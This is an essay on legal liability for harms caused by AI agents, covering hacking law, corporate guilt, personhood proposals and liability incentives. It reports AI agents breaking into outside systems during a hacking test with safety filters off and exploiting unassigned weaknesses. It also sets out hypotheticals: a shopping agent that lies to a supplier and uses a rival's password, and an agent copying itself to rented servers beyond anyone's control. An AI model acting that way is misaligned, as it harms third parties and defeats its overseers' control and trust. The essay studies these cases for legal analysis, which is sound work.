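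In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, and the Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The committee was worried about people who stumble into somebody else's files, but the wording protects companies whose software breaks in unasked too. Congress also barred civil suits under the statute over the negligent design of software.

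### The Morris worm

The best precedent for prosecutors is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to expose weak security without doing harm, so he made the worm check whether each computer already had a copy. But he worried that other programmers would make their computers falsely report one, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and computers crashed across the country. Dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. Morris tried to send instructions for stopping it, but they arrived too late because the network was clogged.

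A jury convicted Morris, and he received probation, community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that he had not intended any damage. The judges held that the crime did not require that intent, because "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the access.

*AI Gone Rogue* (2026), by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish of the law firm Ballard Spahr, relies on *Morris* because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. The cases are alike in that respect but differ on the element in dispute. Morris designed the worm to enter computers on which he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. He did not choose each machine, but he meant to get into machines like them. He misjudged how much damage would follow, whereas OpenAI misjudged whether its agents would get in at all. *Morris* would be a strong precedent against someone who told an AI agent to break into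 a company quietly and then found that it had done serious damage.

*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil suit that Cohen and colleagues also cite, has the same limit. The court let car owners go ahead with a hacking claim over a remote software update that had unintended effects, but Porsche had meant to send the update to those cars.

Anthropic's incidents are a little closer to *Morris*, because its testers did ask the models to break into something, though they thought the targets were part of a simulation. Orin Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review* that most hacking statutes require defendants to know both that they are gaining access and that the access is unauthorised. A tester who believes the target is part of the test does not know that the access is unauthorised. Kerr also found that defendants had disputed the mental element almost only when they admitted knowing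 their access was unauthorised but denied intending damage, so courts have rarely dealt with defendants who truthfully deny meaning to get in.

### Was it reckless?

Cohen and colleagues think that running a capable model with its safeguards off, in a system linked to outside networks, gives prosecutors a "plausible theory of recklessness" under § 1030(a)(5)(B). There is good evidence of recklessness. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) cites a paper on the hacking test, co-written by OpenAI researchers and published two months before the intrusion. One OpenAI model solved 210 of the test's problems, but 90 did not count because the model got in through a weakness other than the assigned one. With OpenAI's normal safety filters on, every attempted attack failed. OpenAI therefore had reason to know that its models looked for other ways in, and that the filters it had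 switched off would have stopped them.

OpenAI could reply that the risk was justified because developers need to know what a model can do without its filters, and because it had put other barriers in place. Voss, a software developer rather than a lawyer, mentions the comparison with a carmaker that removes the brakes for a crash test. OpenAI's reply is weaker if, as the nonprofit LASST says, the agents had already reached the internet in May and OpenAI resumed testing in July.

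But even proof of recklessness would not be enough. As Voss points out, recklessness about the damage satisfies § 1030(a)(5)(B) only if someone intentionally accessed the computer. The statute's wording leaves little room for another reading. Prosecutors would need a way to treat OpenAI's carelessness about access as an intention to gain it.

One possible basis for guilt is wilful blindness, which Alston & Bird discuss. A defendant who deliberately avoids learning a fact can count as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required both a belief that the fact was probably true and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who cancelled a review of the logs for fear of what it would show might qualify, but a team that simply didn't read them would not. Even where the doctrine applies, it substitutes for knowledge, while § 1030(a)(5)(B) requires intention.

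Prosecutors might also argue that Anthropic's rate of incidents suggests a company that runs enough tests can be practically certain of breaking into somebody's system, and the Code defines knowledge as practical certainty. Courts are unlikely to accept this argument. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can also be practically certain that a worker will fall to his death, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing him.

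Ryan Calo, who doubts that courts will impose strict liability for AI, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, a report by the news agency AFP, Calo says a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead. That is closer to the Code's definition of knowledge than to recklessness, so Calo may be setting the bar too high. His conclusion still seems right, because the hacking statute requires the defendant to intend the access. Calo adds that foreseeability should be easier to prove from now on. That will help negligence claimants much more than prosecutors.

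Alston & Bird suggest that a user who gives a capable agent vague instructions might be guilty if the break-in was foreseeable enough. This comes close to treating foreseeability, which belongs to negligence, as intention. A shopkeeper who tells an AI agent to "restock cheaply" has not intended to enter a rival's account, even if a more careful person would have seen the danger. But if the shopkeeper notices that the agent is inside the account and leaves it there to compare prices, a jury could reasonably call the access intentional from then on.

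The lie to the supplier could become a crime in a similar way. Federal wire fraud requires an intent to cheat, but many courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as evidence of that intent. A shopkeeper who discovers that the agent invents rival offers, and keeps using it because the discounts are good, would struggle to persuade a jury that the software alone was responsible for the lies.

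### An executive order and a British statute

On 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 instructs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". This priority expressly covers people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

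Cohen and colleagues think the order adds to the risk for companies that test or deploy AI agents. Voss thinks it is aimed at people who use agents to break in on purpose, which fits the wording better. An executive order cannot create a crime. This one affects which cases prosecutors take up first, but they must still prove intentional access.

British law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the basic offence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, and asks whether releasing a dangerous system recklessly or negligently should be a crime. Section 3 does punish people who recklessly impair a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing to it is unauthorised. Like the American provision, it covers an intruder who is reckless about causing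 damage, but not a company that recklessly lets its AI agent break in.

### Can a company be guilty when none of its staff is?

American law makes it easy to convict a company once an employee has committed a crime, because a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railway's assistant traffic manager paid illegal rebates to favoured customers, and the Supreme Court held that the railway was guilty too.

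Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, predicts that companies will increasingly face criminal liability through AI on this basis, and that courts will ask whether the software acted within the scope of its "employment". That would be a large step, because the rule in *New York Central* passes an employee's guilt on to the employer, and an AI agent has no guilt to pass on. The same objection limits vicarious liability in tort, but judges have more freedom there because the rule of lenity, which helped Perplexity against Amazon, does not apply.

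Prosecutors can sometimes prove what a company knew by adding together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as federal law required. The appeal court approved an instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, even if that knowledge was divided among departments.

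Pooling employees' knowledge might help prosecutors show that OpenAI was reckless. One employee may have known that agents had reached the internet, another that the filters were off, and a third that Hugging Face was likely to hold the test's answers. But their combined knowledge does not amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face's computers, and there is no sign that any of them had even part of one.

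When somebody dies, though, prosecutors can often use offences that require recklessness or criminal negligence rather than intention. If an escaped AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, they could consider involuntary manslaughter without proving that anyone meant the agent to access those computers.

### Deaths on the road

The closest prosecutions involve self-driving cars. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, but prosecutors announced a year later that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. They charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

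In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. News reports described it as the first US felony case against someone using a widely available driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

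In both cases a person had the job of watching the road, so prosecutors could blame someone whose failure was easy to explain to a jury. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. An AI agent that works through the night may have no one assigned to watch it, though an employee who approves its requests too quickly could be blamed in a similar way.

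Manufacturers are harder to convict. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. The state argued that Ford's executives knew of the defect and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. Marjorie Knoller's case shows how strong the evidence may have to be. Her two dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. People had repeatedly warned her about the dogs, which had been out of control or threatened someone in about 30 incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court held that such a conviction requires awareness of endangering another person's life.

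Just Security concludes that a developer might be guilty if it ignored repeated, specific warnings of serious harm. California alleges 80 or more losses of control against OpenAI, compared with Knoller's 30 incidents, but most of OpenAI's may have endangered nobody, whereas Knoller knew that her dogs might kill somebody. OpenAI's incidents would matter much more if a later escape killed someone.

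Britain has legislated on this question for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself, and each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its maker or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat does not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. They must still take over when the car signals them to, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

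The company does not become guilty of dangerous driving in the driver's place. If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds what it should disclose, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This arrangement could work well for AI agents, because people conceal test results, and a court can investigate their states of mind. But it depends on a regulator authorising the product first, and the July intrusion involved a model that OpenAI had not released to anyone.

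### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The clearest criminal investigation of an AI developer in 2026 concerned a chatbot. On 21 April, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that state prosecutors were investigating OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, in which two people died. The Capitolist's *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that the prosecutors had reviewed the suspect's chats with ChatGPT. They were considering Florida's law on principals, which covers anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT gave specific advice about weapons, timing and location. The Florida Attorney General's Office says the state's subpoenas asked for lists of executives and of staff working on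 ChatGPT, which is consistent with looking for individuals who knew something.

This case is easier than the July intrusion in one respect, because a human is accused of the main crime. But guilt for helping someone commit a crime normally requires wanting the crime to succeed.

Just Security compares two earlier prosecutions. The government won convictions against managers of the website Backpage, who had helped advertisers disguise offers of prostitution. It also prosecuted FedEx, which kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings but treated them like any other customer. The government dropped that case four days into the trial. OpenAI, which offers the same chatbot to everyone, looks more like FedEx. In a speech in August 2025, a senior Justice Department official said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

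No charges appear to have followed, although Uthmeier brought his civil suit in June. In September, with the criminal investigation still open, he proposed legislation that, according to Espy (2026) in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, would create criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes. The proposal suggests that he does not expect existing law to be enough.

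Other states are investigating the July intrusion itself. Alabama's subpoena is based on consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Delaware's Department of Justice, which handles criminal prosecutions and civil cases, has also subpoenaed OpenAI (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

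### Punishing the software

When he announced the Florida investigation, Uthmeier said that the chatbot would face a murder charge "if that bot were a person" (Gold, 2026, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*). The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy had already argued, in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), that software could be guilty of a crime in its own right. In his view, criminal law defines knowledge as taking in facts and understanding them, and intention as having a purpose, so a sufficiently capable program could have both without any moral sense. He also proposed deleting software in place of execution, and taking it out of use for a period in place of prison.

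Such a punishment would probably add little. Hundreds of agents running on a couple of models took part in the July attack, and deleting one copy of a model does not affect the others. Alston & Bird report that OpenAI has already withdrawn the unreleased model from use, without a trial. The police can also seize software like any other tool. Voss describes a Swiss art collective that gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random things from illegal online markets. After the program bought ten ecstasy pills, the police held it for three months, dropped the case and returned everything except the drugs.

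In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered in detail whether AI systems themselves should be convicted of crimes. They did not think the idea absurd, since the law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own either. They thought a conviction might express society's condemnation of what the system did, and might make owners more careful because they could lose a valuable system. But they rejected the idea because it would require drastic changes to criminal law, and smaller changes combined with more civil liability would bring most of the benefits.

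One such change would be to punish people who fail to take proper care in developing or using AI. An offence of recklessly releasing or testing a dangerous system would close the gap that Mishcon de Reya identified. Prosecutors would have to prove what the developer's staff knew about the risk before the test began, which they could do with e-mails, test reports and witnesses. Members of Congress have also proposed new offences.

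## Would it be better to treat AI agents as something other than instruments?

If a human buyer had lied to the supplier to get the discount, the shop would have had to pay damages, but the supplier may recover nothing because an AI agent told the lie. Scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to remove that difference. Some proposals would only change what the supplier must prove about the people behind the software. Others would give the AI agent legal duties or make it a legal person.

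### Reasonable care in place of guilty knowledge

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that when software causes harm, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used it took reasonable care, even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human. They argue that the law asks what a defendant actually knew or intended mainly to protect human freedom. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because an easier test would scare people away from public debate. That concern does not apply to software, which cannot be scared. Stricter rules, such as a fiduciary's duties, would not change.

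Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a man's crimes and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot's developer like the maker of a badly designed product, and ask how carefully the developer had chosen the training data, filtered the output and tested for this danger. A person who publishes the list has intentions, unlike the chatbot, so the ordinary rules would mostly apply to them.

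On this approach the supplier would have to show that the shopkeeper or the developer had done too little to prevent the AI agent from making false statements, not that any person had lied. That could be an improvement on an ordinary negligence claim, since damages for fraud include purely financial loss. The rival could sue over the login without proving that anyone meant to enter its account. The result for the $20,000 order would not change, because contract law already goes by outward conduct.

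But the people held liable would be human, and the stricter tests protect their freedom. Ayres and Balkin reply that the public's interest in hearing what a chatbot produces doesn't justify more protection than a human speaker gets. This is a good answer for a company whose chatbot falsely accuses people of crimes, but it would be a poor reason to convict a careless shopkeeper of hacking. Their two examples, defamation and copyright, mostly concern civil liability, where the proposal is much safer.

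A test of reasonable care also leaves a gap, because the supplier may get nothing if the shopkeeper and the developer were both careful. A careful employer, by contrast, pays for an employee's lie. Ayres and Balkin partly deal with this by saying that users should be responsible for AI agents as principals are for legal agents, and that courts should presume that software intends the foreseeable results of its actions. Both proposals go well beyond a test of reasonable care.

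### Treating the software's conduct as a person's

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that intent in law has never simply meant what a person was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man who had signed away his farm said he had been joking, and the court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour had looked serious. Courts convict companies, which have no minds, by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court may treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional when that helps to assign responsibility, and then attribute the conduct to a human or a company.

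In an experiment, they also told an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, and sabotaged the work with missing software, refused permissions and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials the agent kept changing its methods but never replaced the goal with another, even when it gave up. Courts infer purpose from that kind of persistence in people, so the result gives some support to calling the login to the rival's account purposeful. It is little help in assessing the lie, because persistence is not evidence of what the speaker believed.

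Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors: how much the AI agent decided for itself, whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles, whether its design invited people to trust it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. The last two are not really about intention. A hospital system that nobody can explain is no more purposeful than an explainable one in a shop, although the people it harms may deserve more help proving their claims.

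Gervais and Nay argue that the law could count software's acts as intentional without making the software a legal person under another name. A finding of intent in tort, for example, would not carry over to criminal law. Liability would always rest with a human or a company, and the AI agent would gain no right to own property, sue or make contracts for itself. Their argument is persuasive, because a judge in the shop example could treat the lie as a buyer's fraud and order the shop to pay without treating the software as owing the money.

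It is less clear when the developer should pay instead of the shop. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among developers, deployers, users and the firms that build AI into other products, according to what each controlled, but they give no formula.

### Rhode Island's bill

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would have made the developer of a very large model strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using it. The test was whether an adult human who did the same thing would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. For torts that require a particular state of mind, the jury would have presumed that the AI had it if a human acting the same way would have. The developer could have tried to rebut this presumption, but not by arguing that software has no mind. It could also have avoided liability by proving that the model met the standard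 of care for humans who do the same work.

The bill applied only if neither the user nor a firm that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) explains that victims in such cases probably cannot sue the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

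The rival might have recovered from the developer under this bill, since a person who used a stolen password would have committed a crime. The supplier's chances were worse because the bill covered only injuries that meet the "actual harm element" of a negligence claim, and a court might have read those words to exclude lost money.

The condition about anticipation would have created another gap. Suppose the shopkeeper had read that AI agents misuse passwords and took sensible precautions, but harm happened anyway. The rival could not have won a negligence claim against a careful shopkeeper, and could not have used the bill against the developer, because the shopkeeper had anticipated the risk. The bill would have covered less as the public learned more about AI agents.

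The sponsors' second attempt, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), fixed this by excusing the developer only if the user or modifier had intended the conduct or been negligent. It also dropped the size threshold and let users claim. But it made the defence of meeting human standards absolute, even against claims under existing law. A company whose software drove as well as an ordinary driver could then have defeated a product liability suit over a cheap safety feature it had left out, leaving some victims worse off than without the bill.

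TechNet (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the presumed state of mind an "unworkable legal fiction". That seems too strong, since juries already infer what people knew from what they did. TechNet made a better point that there may be no human job to supply the standard of care for general-purpose models. A jury could compare the shop's AI agent with a human buyer because it was doing a buyer's job, but a comparison would be much harder for hundreds of AI agents attacking a network together. TechNet also objected that a developer who gives a model away could be liable for a stranger's use of it, a risk that grew when the second bill dropped the size threshold.

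Neither version passed. A Senate committee held the companion bill for further study in March 2025, according to BillTrack50, and the 2026 bill was also held in the House a year later. Castro (2026), in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*, lists the 2026 bill among the session's failures.

### The software's design as evidence about people

A court could also keep the existing liability rules and change the evidence it uses to apply them. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several helper agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and did not know about the copying, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool.

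Mukherjee and Chang would have the court use the goals the system pursued as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for reasonable care. The court would also graph how each person and each AI system contributed to the harm, and use the graph to divide the blame. They call this a "permeable" fiction, because the court looks through the software to the human choices that shaped it.

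In the shopkeeper's case, the court might ask what the developer had rewarded the AI agent for during training, and whether any safeguard stopped it from using passwords it hadn't been given. If the developer had rewarded low prices and built no safeguard, the developer would bear most of the blame for the login. If the shopkeeper had switched the safeguard off, most of the blame would shift to the shopkeeper.

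However, an AI agent's goal may not be anybody's goal. The agent may lie to get a discount even though its developer spent months training it not to. Looking through the software to the people behind it works well for safeguards, because a person decided whether to include them. It works less well for the other two features. If the agent's log contained a prediction that the supplier would believe the false claim, a person who read the log would have known about the lie, but the prediction does not show that anyone read the log and is at most evidence that someone should have.

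### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the danger that AI agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if humans did them. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, it proposes that developers design AI agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions, even when breaking the law would help the user. The law would place duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily making them legal persons. Because AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language, developers would not have to turn every statute into code, and an agent could ask for help with a difficult case.

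Such an AI agent should have left the rival's password alone, but the negotiation with the supplier would have been harder for it. Under US law, a buyer can generally say the shop can't go above $4 a box when it could pay $5, but inventing an offer from a competitor can be fraud. An AI agent that refused to bluff would be a poor negotiator, and one that misjudged which bluffs are legal could break the law.

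If the AI agent lied anyway, it would breach its legal duty and so commit the kind of wrong that vicarious liability requires, which it cannot currently commit. The supplier could then seek to hold the shop liable, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs.

Critics can reply that a legal duty means little when it falls on an AI agent, which has no money and fears no punishment. The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues does not depend on fear, since the developer is supposed to build in compliance before the agent starts work. But if the duty works through the developer, a legislature could impose it on the developer directly, by forbidding companies to supply AI agents that break the law or by making them pay when it happens. A duty on the agent would usefully add a common test for every product and a wrong on which to base vicarious liability, but a statute could provide both without such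 a duty.

Giving AI agents legal duties without rights also has an ugly precedent in American slavery, when courts convicted enslaved people of crimes while the law treated them as property for most other purposes. The comparison has moral force only if AI agents have interests of their own, which nobody has established.

### AI agents as legal persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually have the status of "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they caused. The European Commission never proposed such a law, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Buocz and Eisenberger, whom Gervais and Nay discuss, regard a legal person as just a bundle of legal rules. They think the 2017 idea failed because the Parliament had not worked out which rules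 it wanted.

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised the question again in a July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. It described legal personality for some AI systems as a possible, if radical, response to cases in which AI causes harm and no person is liable. The Commission made no recommendation and doubted that existing systems were advanced enough to justify the step.

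If the shop's AI agent were a legal person working for the shop, the supplier could sue the agent for fraud and the shop as its employer. The rival could sue the agent for trespass. The shop would probably still owe the $20,000, because the rules on apparent authority would apply to the agent as they do to a human buyer. In theory, the victims would be better off than they are now.

The developer might be better off too. Schools do not pay for frauds committed by their former pupils, and a developer could argue similarly about a model it trained and released. Personhood would also revive the argument, which California has barred, that the AI agent's own act broke the chain of causation.

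### Companies and Roman slaves

Supporters of AI personhood often point to companies, which own property, make contracts and stand trial without having bodies or minds. Companies show that a legal person need not be human, but they act through people. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, including Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols and rivers, have had human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, acts in the world without legal status, sometimes with no identifiable human behind it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) makes the related point that when a river is a legal person, that person is really an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning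 the water.

A company usually has some money that its owners put in, and the law can tell one company from another. If AI agents were legal persons, it would be hard to say how many took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If each copy counted as a separate person, a developer could start a new one with a clean record whenever an old one was sued.

Software may already be able to use a company's legal personality. Gervais and Nay say that in several US states AI systems can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could write a company agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and then leave. Other scholars doubt that a company could last without any human or corporate members. If it can, the shop's AI agent could order $20,000 of stock for a company with $300 in the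 bank. A court might make the founder pay if the company was a sham, but the wholesaler would have to prove that it was.

Roman law offers a different model. A Roman slave was not a legal person, but a master could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to manage and trade with. Mukherjee and Chang explain that creditors could then sue the master. The master owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction, but no more than the fund was worth if the slave had merely been managing it.

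Under this rule, the shop's $5,000 budget would be the fund. Because the shopkeeper had not ordered the $20,000 purchase, the wholesaler could collect at most $5,000 and would bear the rest of the loss. Present law, by contrast, would probably let the wholesaler hold the shop to the whole contract. Businesses would have to check an AI agent's fund before dealing with it, but payment software could do this quickly, so the rule might work for purchases.

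A fund like the one Roman masters let slaves manage would do little for people who never chose to deal with the AI agent. When a slave injured somebody, Roman law generally let the master choose between paying for the harm and handing the slave over to the victim. A rival harmed by a shop's AI agent would have no use for a copy of the agent, and the shop could replace the copy in minutes. The Roman rules also relied on human hopes and fears, since a slave who managed the fund well might use it to buy freedom and one who managed it badly faced punishment. They are also an odd argument for making AI agents legal persons, because the Romans held masters liable without treating slaves as persons.

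### Harms with no answerable party

The best argument for personhood is that without it, some victims would have nobody to sue. Philosophers and lawyers have written about this "responsibility gap" for more than 20 years, and Alexander and colleagues list several who believe it already exists.

Legal personhood for an AI agent would help a supplier who lost money through nobody's carelessness only if the agent had money. Suppose a statute required the developer to give each AI agent $100,000 when it went to work. A victim who lost $60,000 could collect in full, but one who lost $1 million would be $900,000 short. The legislature could instead make the developer insure against the same harms, or make it strictly liable, and the money would still come from the developer. The main difference is that personhood would cap what the developer pays, as limited liability caps what a company's shareholders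 can lose.

Another is the victim of an AI agent that nobody appears to own. The agent might have copied itself to rented servers, paid for them with cryptocurrency, and kept running after the firm that launched it closed. Suing the agent as a legal person would be useless if its account were empty, and if the account held money, a court would not need to make the agent a person to reach it. Courts have long been able to decide claims to property whose owner is missing. Alexander and colleagues mention the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, which was brought against the wine itself, though nobody thought the wine was responsible for anything.

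Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering AI agents so that their owners can be found. Each AI agent would be a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies, and its legal authority could be revoked. Registration does not help against an operator who ignores the register, as they recognise, but businesses could refuse to deal with unregistered AI agents. In the rival's case, an entry in the register would be more useful than being able to sue the AI agent itself, because it would lead to someone who could pay damages.

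So personhood would add little compensation that insurance or strict liability could not provide, and it would give developers a new defence. The case for personhood would need a reason other than compensating victims. Alexander and colleagues think that treating every future AI system as an object could eventually make the law incoherent, for instance if people want to marry robot companions or leave them an inheritance. They distinguish persons the law creates for convenience, such as companies, from persons it recognises because of what they are, such as human beings. An AI system with a claim to the second kind of personhood would raise a moral question separate from who owes the supplier money.

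### States that forbid AI personhood

Several US states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy. Its sponsors were worried about AI chief executives and chatbots running for office, as Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) explains.

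Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no "more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The bill reached a Senate committee in April but evidently did not become law, since High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that by June Maynard was talking about bringing some of his ideas back in future sessions. An Ohio bill that would also declare AI systems nonsentient was still in a House committee in April, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page, and will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's term ends this month.

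Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington that share a list of 11 things that can never be persons, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. The Washington sponsor was reacting to a local vote that gave a river legal rights. The article listed all three bills as pending in June, but the states' regular sessions had ended by then, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

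Maynard wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". A ban on AI personhood closes off one way of doing that, but it does not establish whom the rival can sue. It also does not clearly prevent software from running a legal person, as in Bayern's company without members. A legislature that wants companies to pay for what their AI agents do has to enact a rule requiring them to pay, as the Rhode Island sponsors tried to do.

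Rost objects that these laws have no expiry date and no procedure for review. Some of them also declare that AI is not conscious, which is a scientific claim. In a survey Rost cites, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that the evidence had changed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June.

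## Do these rules lead developers to build safer agents?

The rules on who pays for an AI agent's mistakes also affect how much companies do to prevent them, because a developer that expects to pay for more of the harm has a stronger reason to prevent it. Developers of AI agents can often expect to pay for much less harm than they risk causing, which weakens that incentive.

### The price of an accident

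Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm to strangers. The expected loss (probability times harm) is $1 million. A safeguard costing $0.4 million would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $0.25 million. Society would avoid $0.75 million of expected harm for $0.4 million, and a developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the safeguard out of self-interest.

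If the developer expects to pay only 30% of the time, the safeguard saves it 30% of $0.75 million, or $0.225 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer skips it. The developer would have to expect to pay at least 53% of the time for the safeguard to be worth buying.

Nobody has measured how often victims of harm caused by AI agents recover damages, but the percentage is probably low for many kinds of harm. The rule against tort damages for purely financial loss defeats many business claims, some victims never notice an intrusion, and others cannot afford to sue.

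Courts could in theory make up the difference by raising damages. If victims collect 30% of the time, awards of about $167 million for a $50 million harm would restore the full incentive. Economists use this argument to justify punitive damages for wrongs that often go undetected. But judges do not know how often victims collect, and most states reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than carelessness.

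### Negligence and strict liability as incentives

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory of how the two main rules, strict liability and negligence, affect behaviour. If victims always sue and courts make no mistakes, both rules lead the developer to buy a $0.4 million safeguard that saves $0.75 million. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident, so it has a reason to prevent them. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless, and skipping this safeguard would be careless.

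Negligence can give the stronger incentive when victims collect only some of the time. Suppose they collect in 45% of cases. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer 45% of $0.75 million, or about $0.34 million, so the developer still skips it. Under negligence, a developer with the safeguard owes nothing, so the safeguard saves 45% of the full $1 million, or $0.45 million, and the developer buys it. This advantage disappears if having to prove carelessness cuts victims' success rate below 40%.

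Strict liability is better than negligence at controlling how much of a risky activity companies do. Suppose that even a carefully built AI agent causes an average of $30 of harm to strangers each year, and that some customers value it at only $20 more than it costs to provide. Under negligence, the careful developer pays none of the $30, so it sells to those customers, and society loses $10 on each sale. Under strict liability, the developer has to add the $30 to its price, and those customers stop buying. The same problem arises with testing, because a negligence court would ask how well a company ran its hacking tests but would rarely ask whether it needed to run so many.

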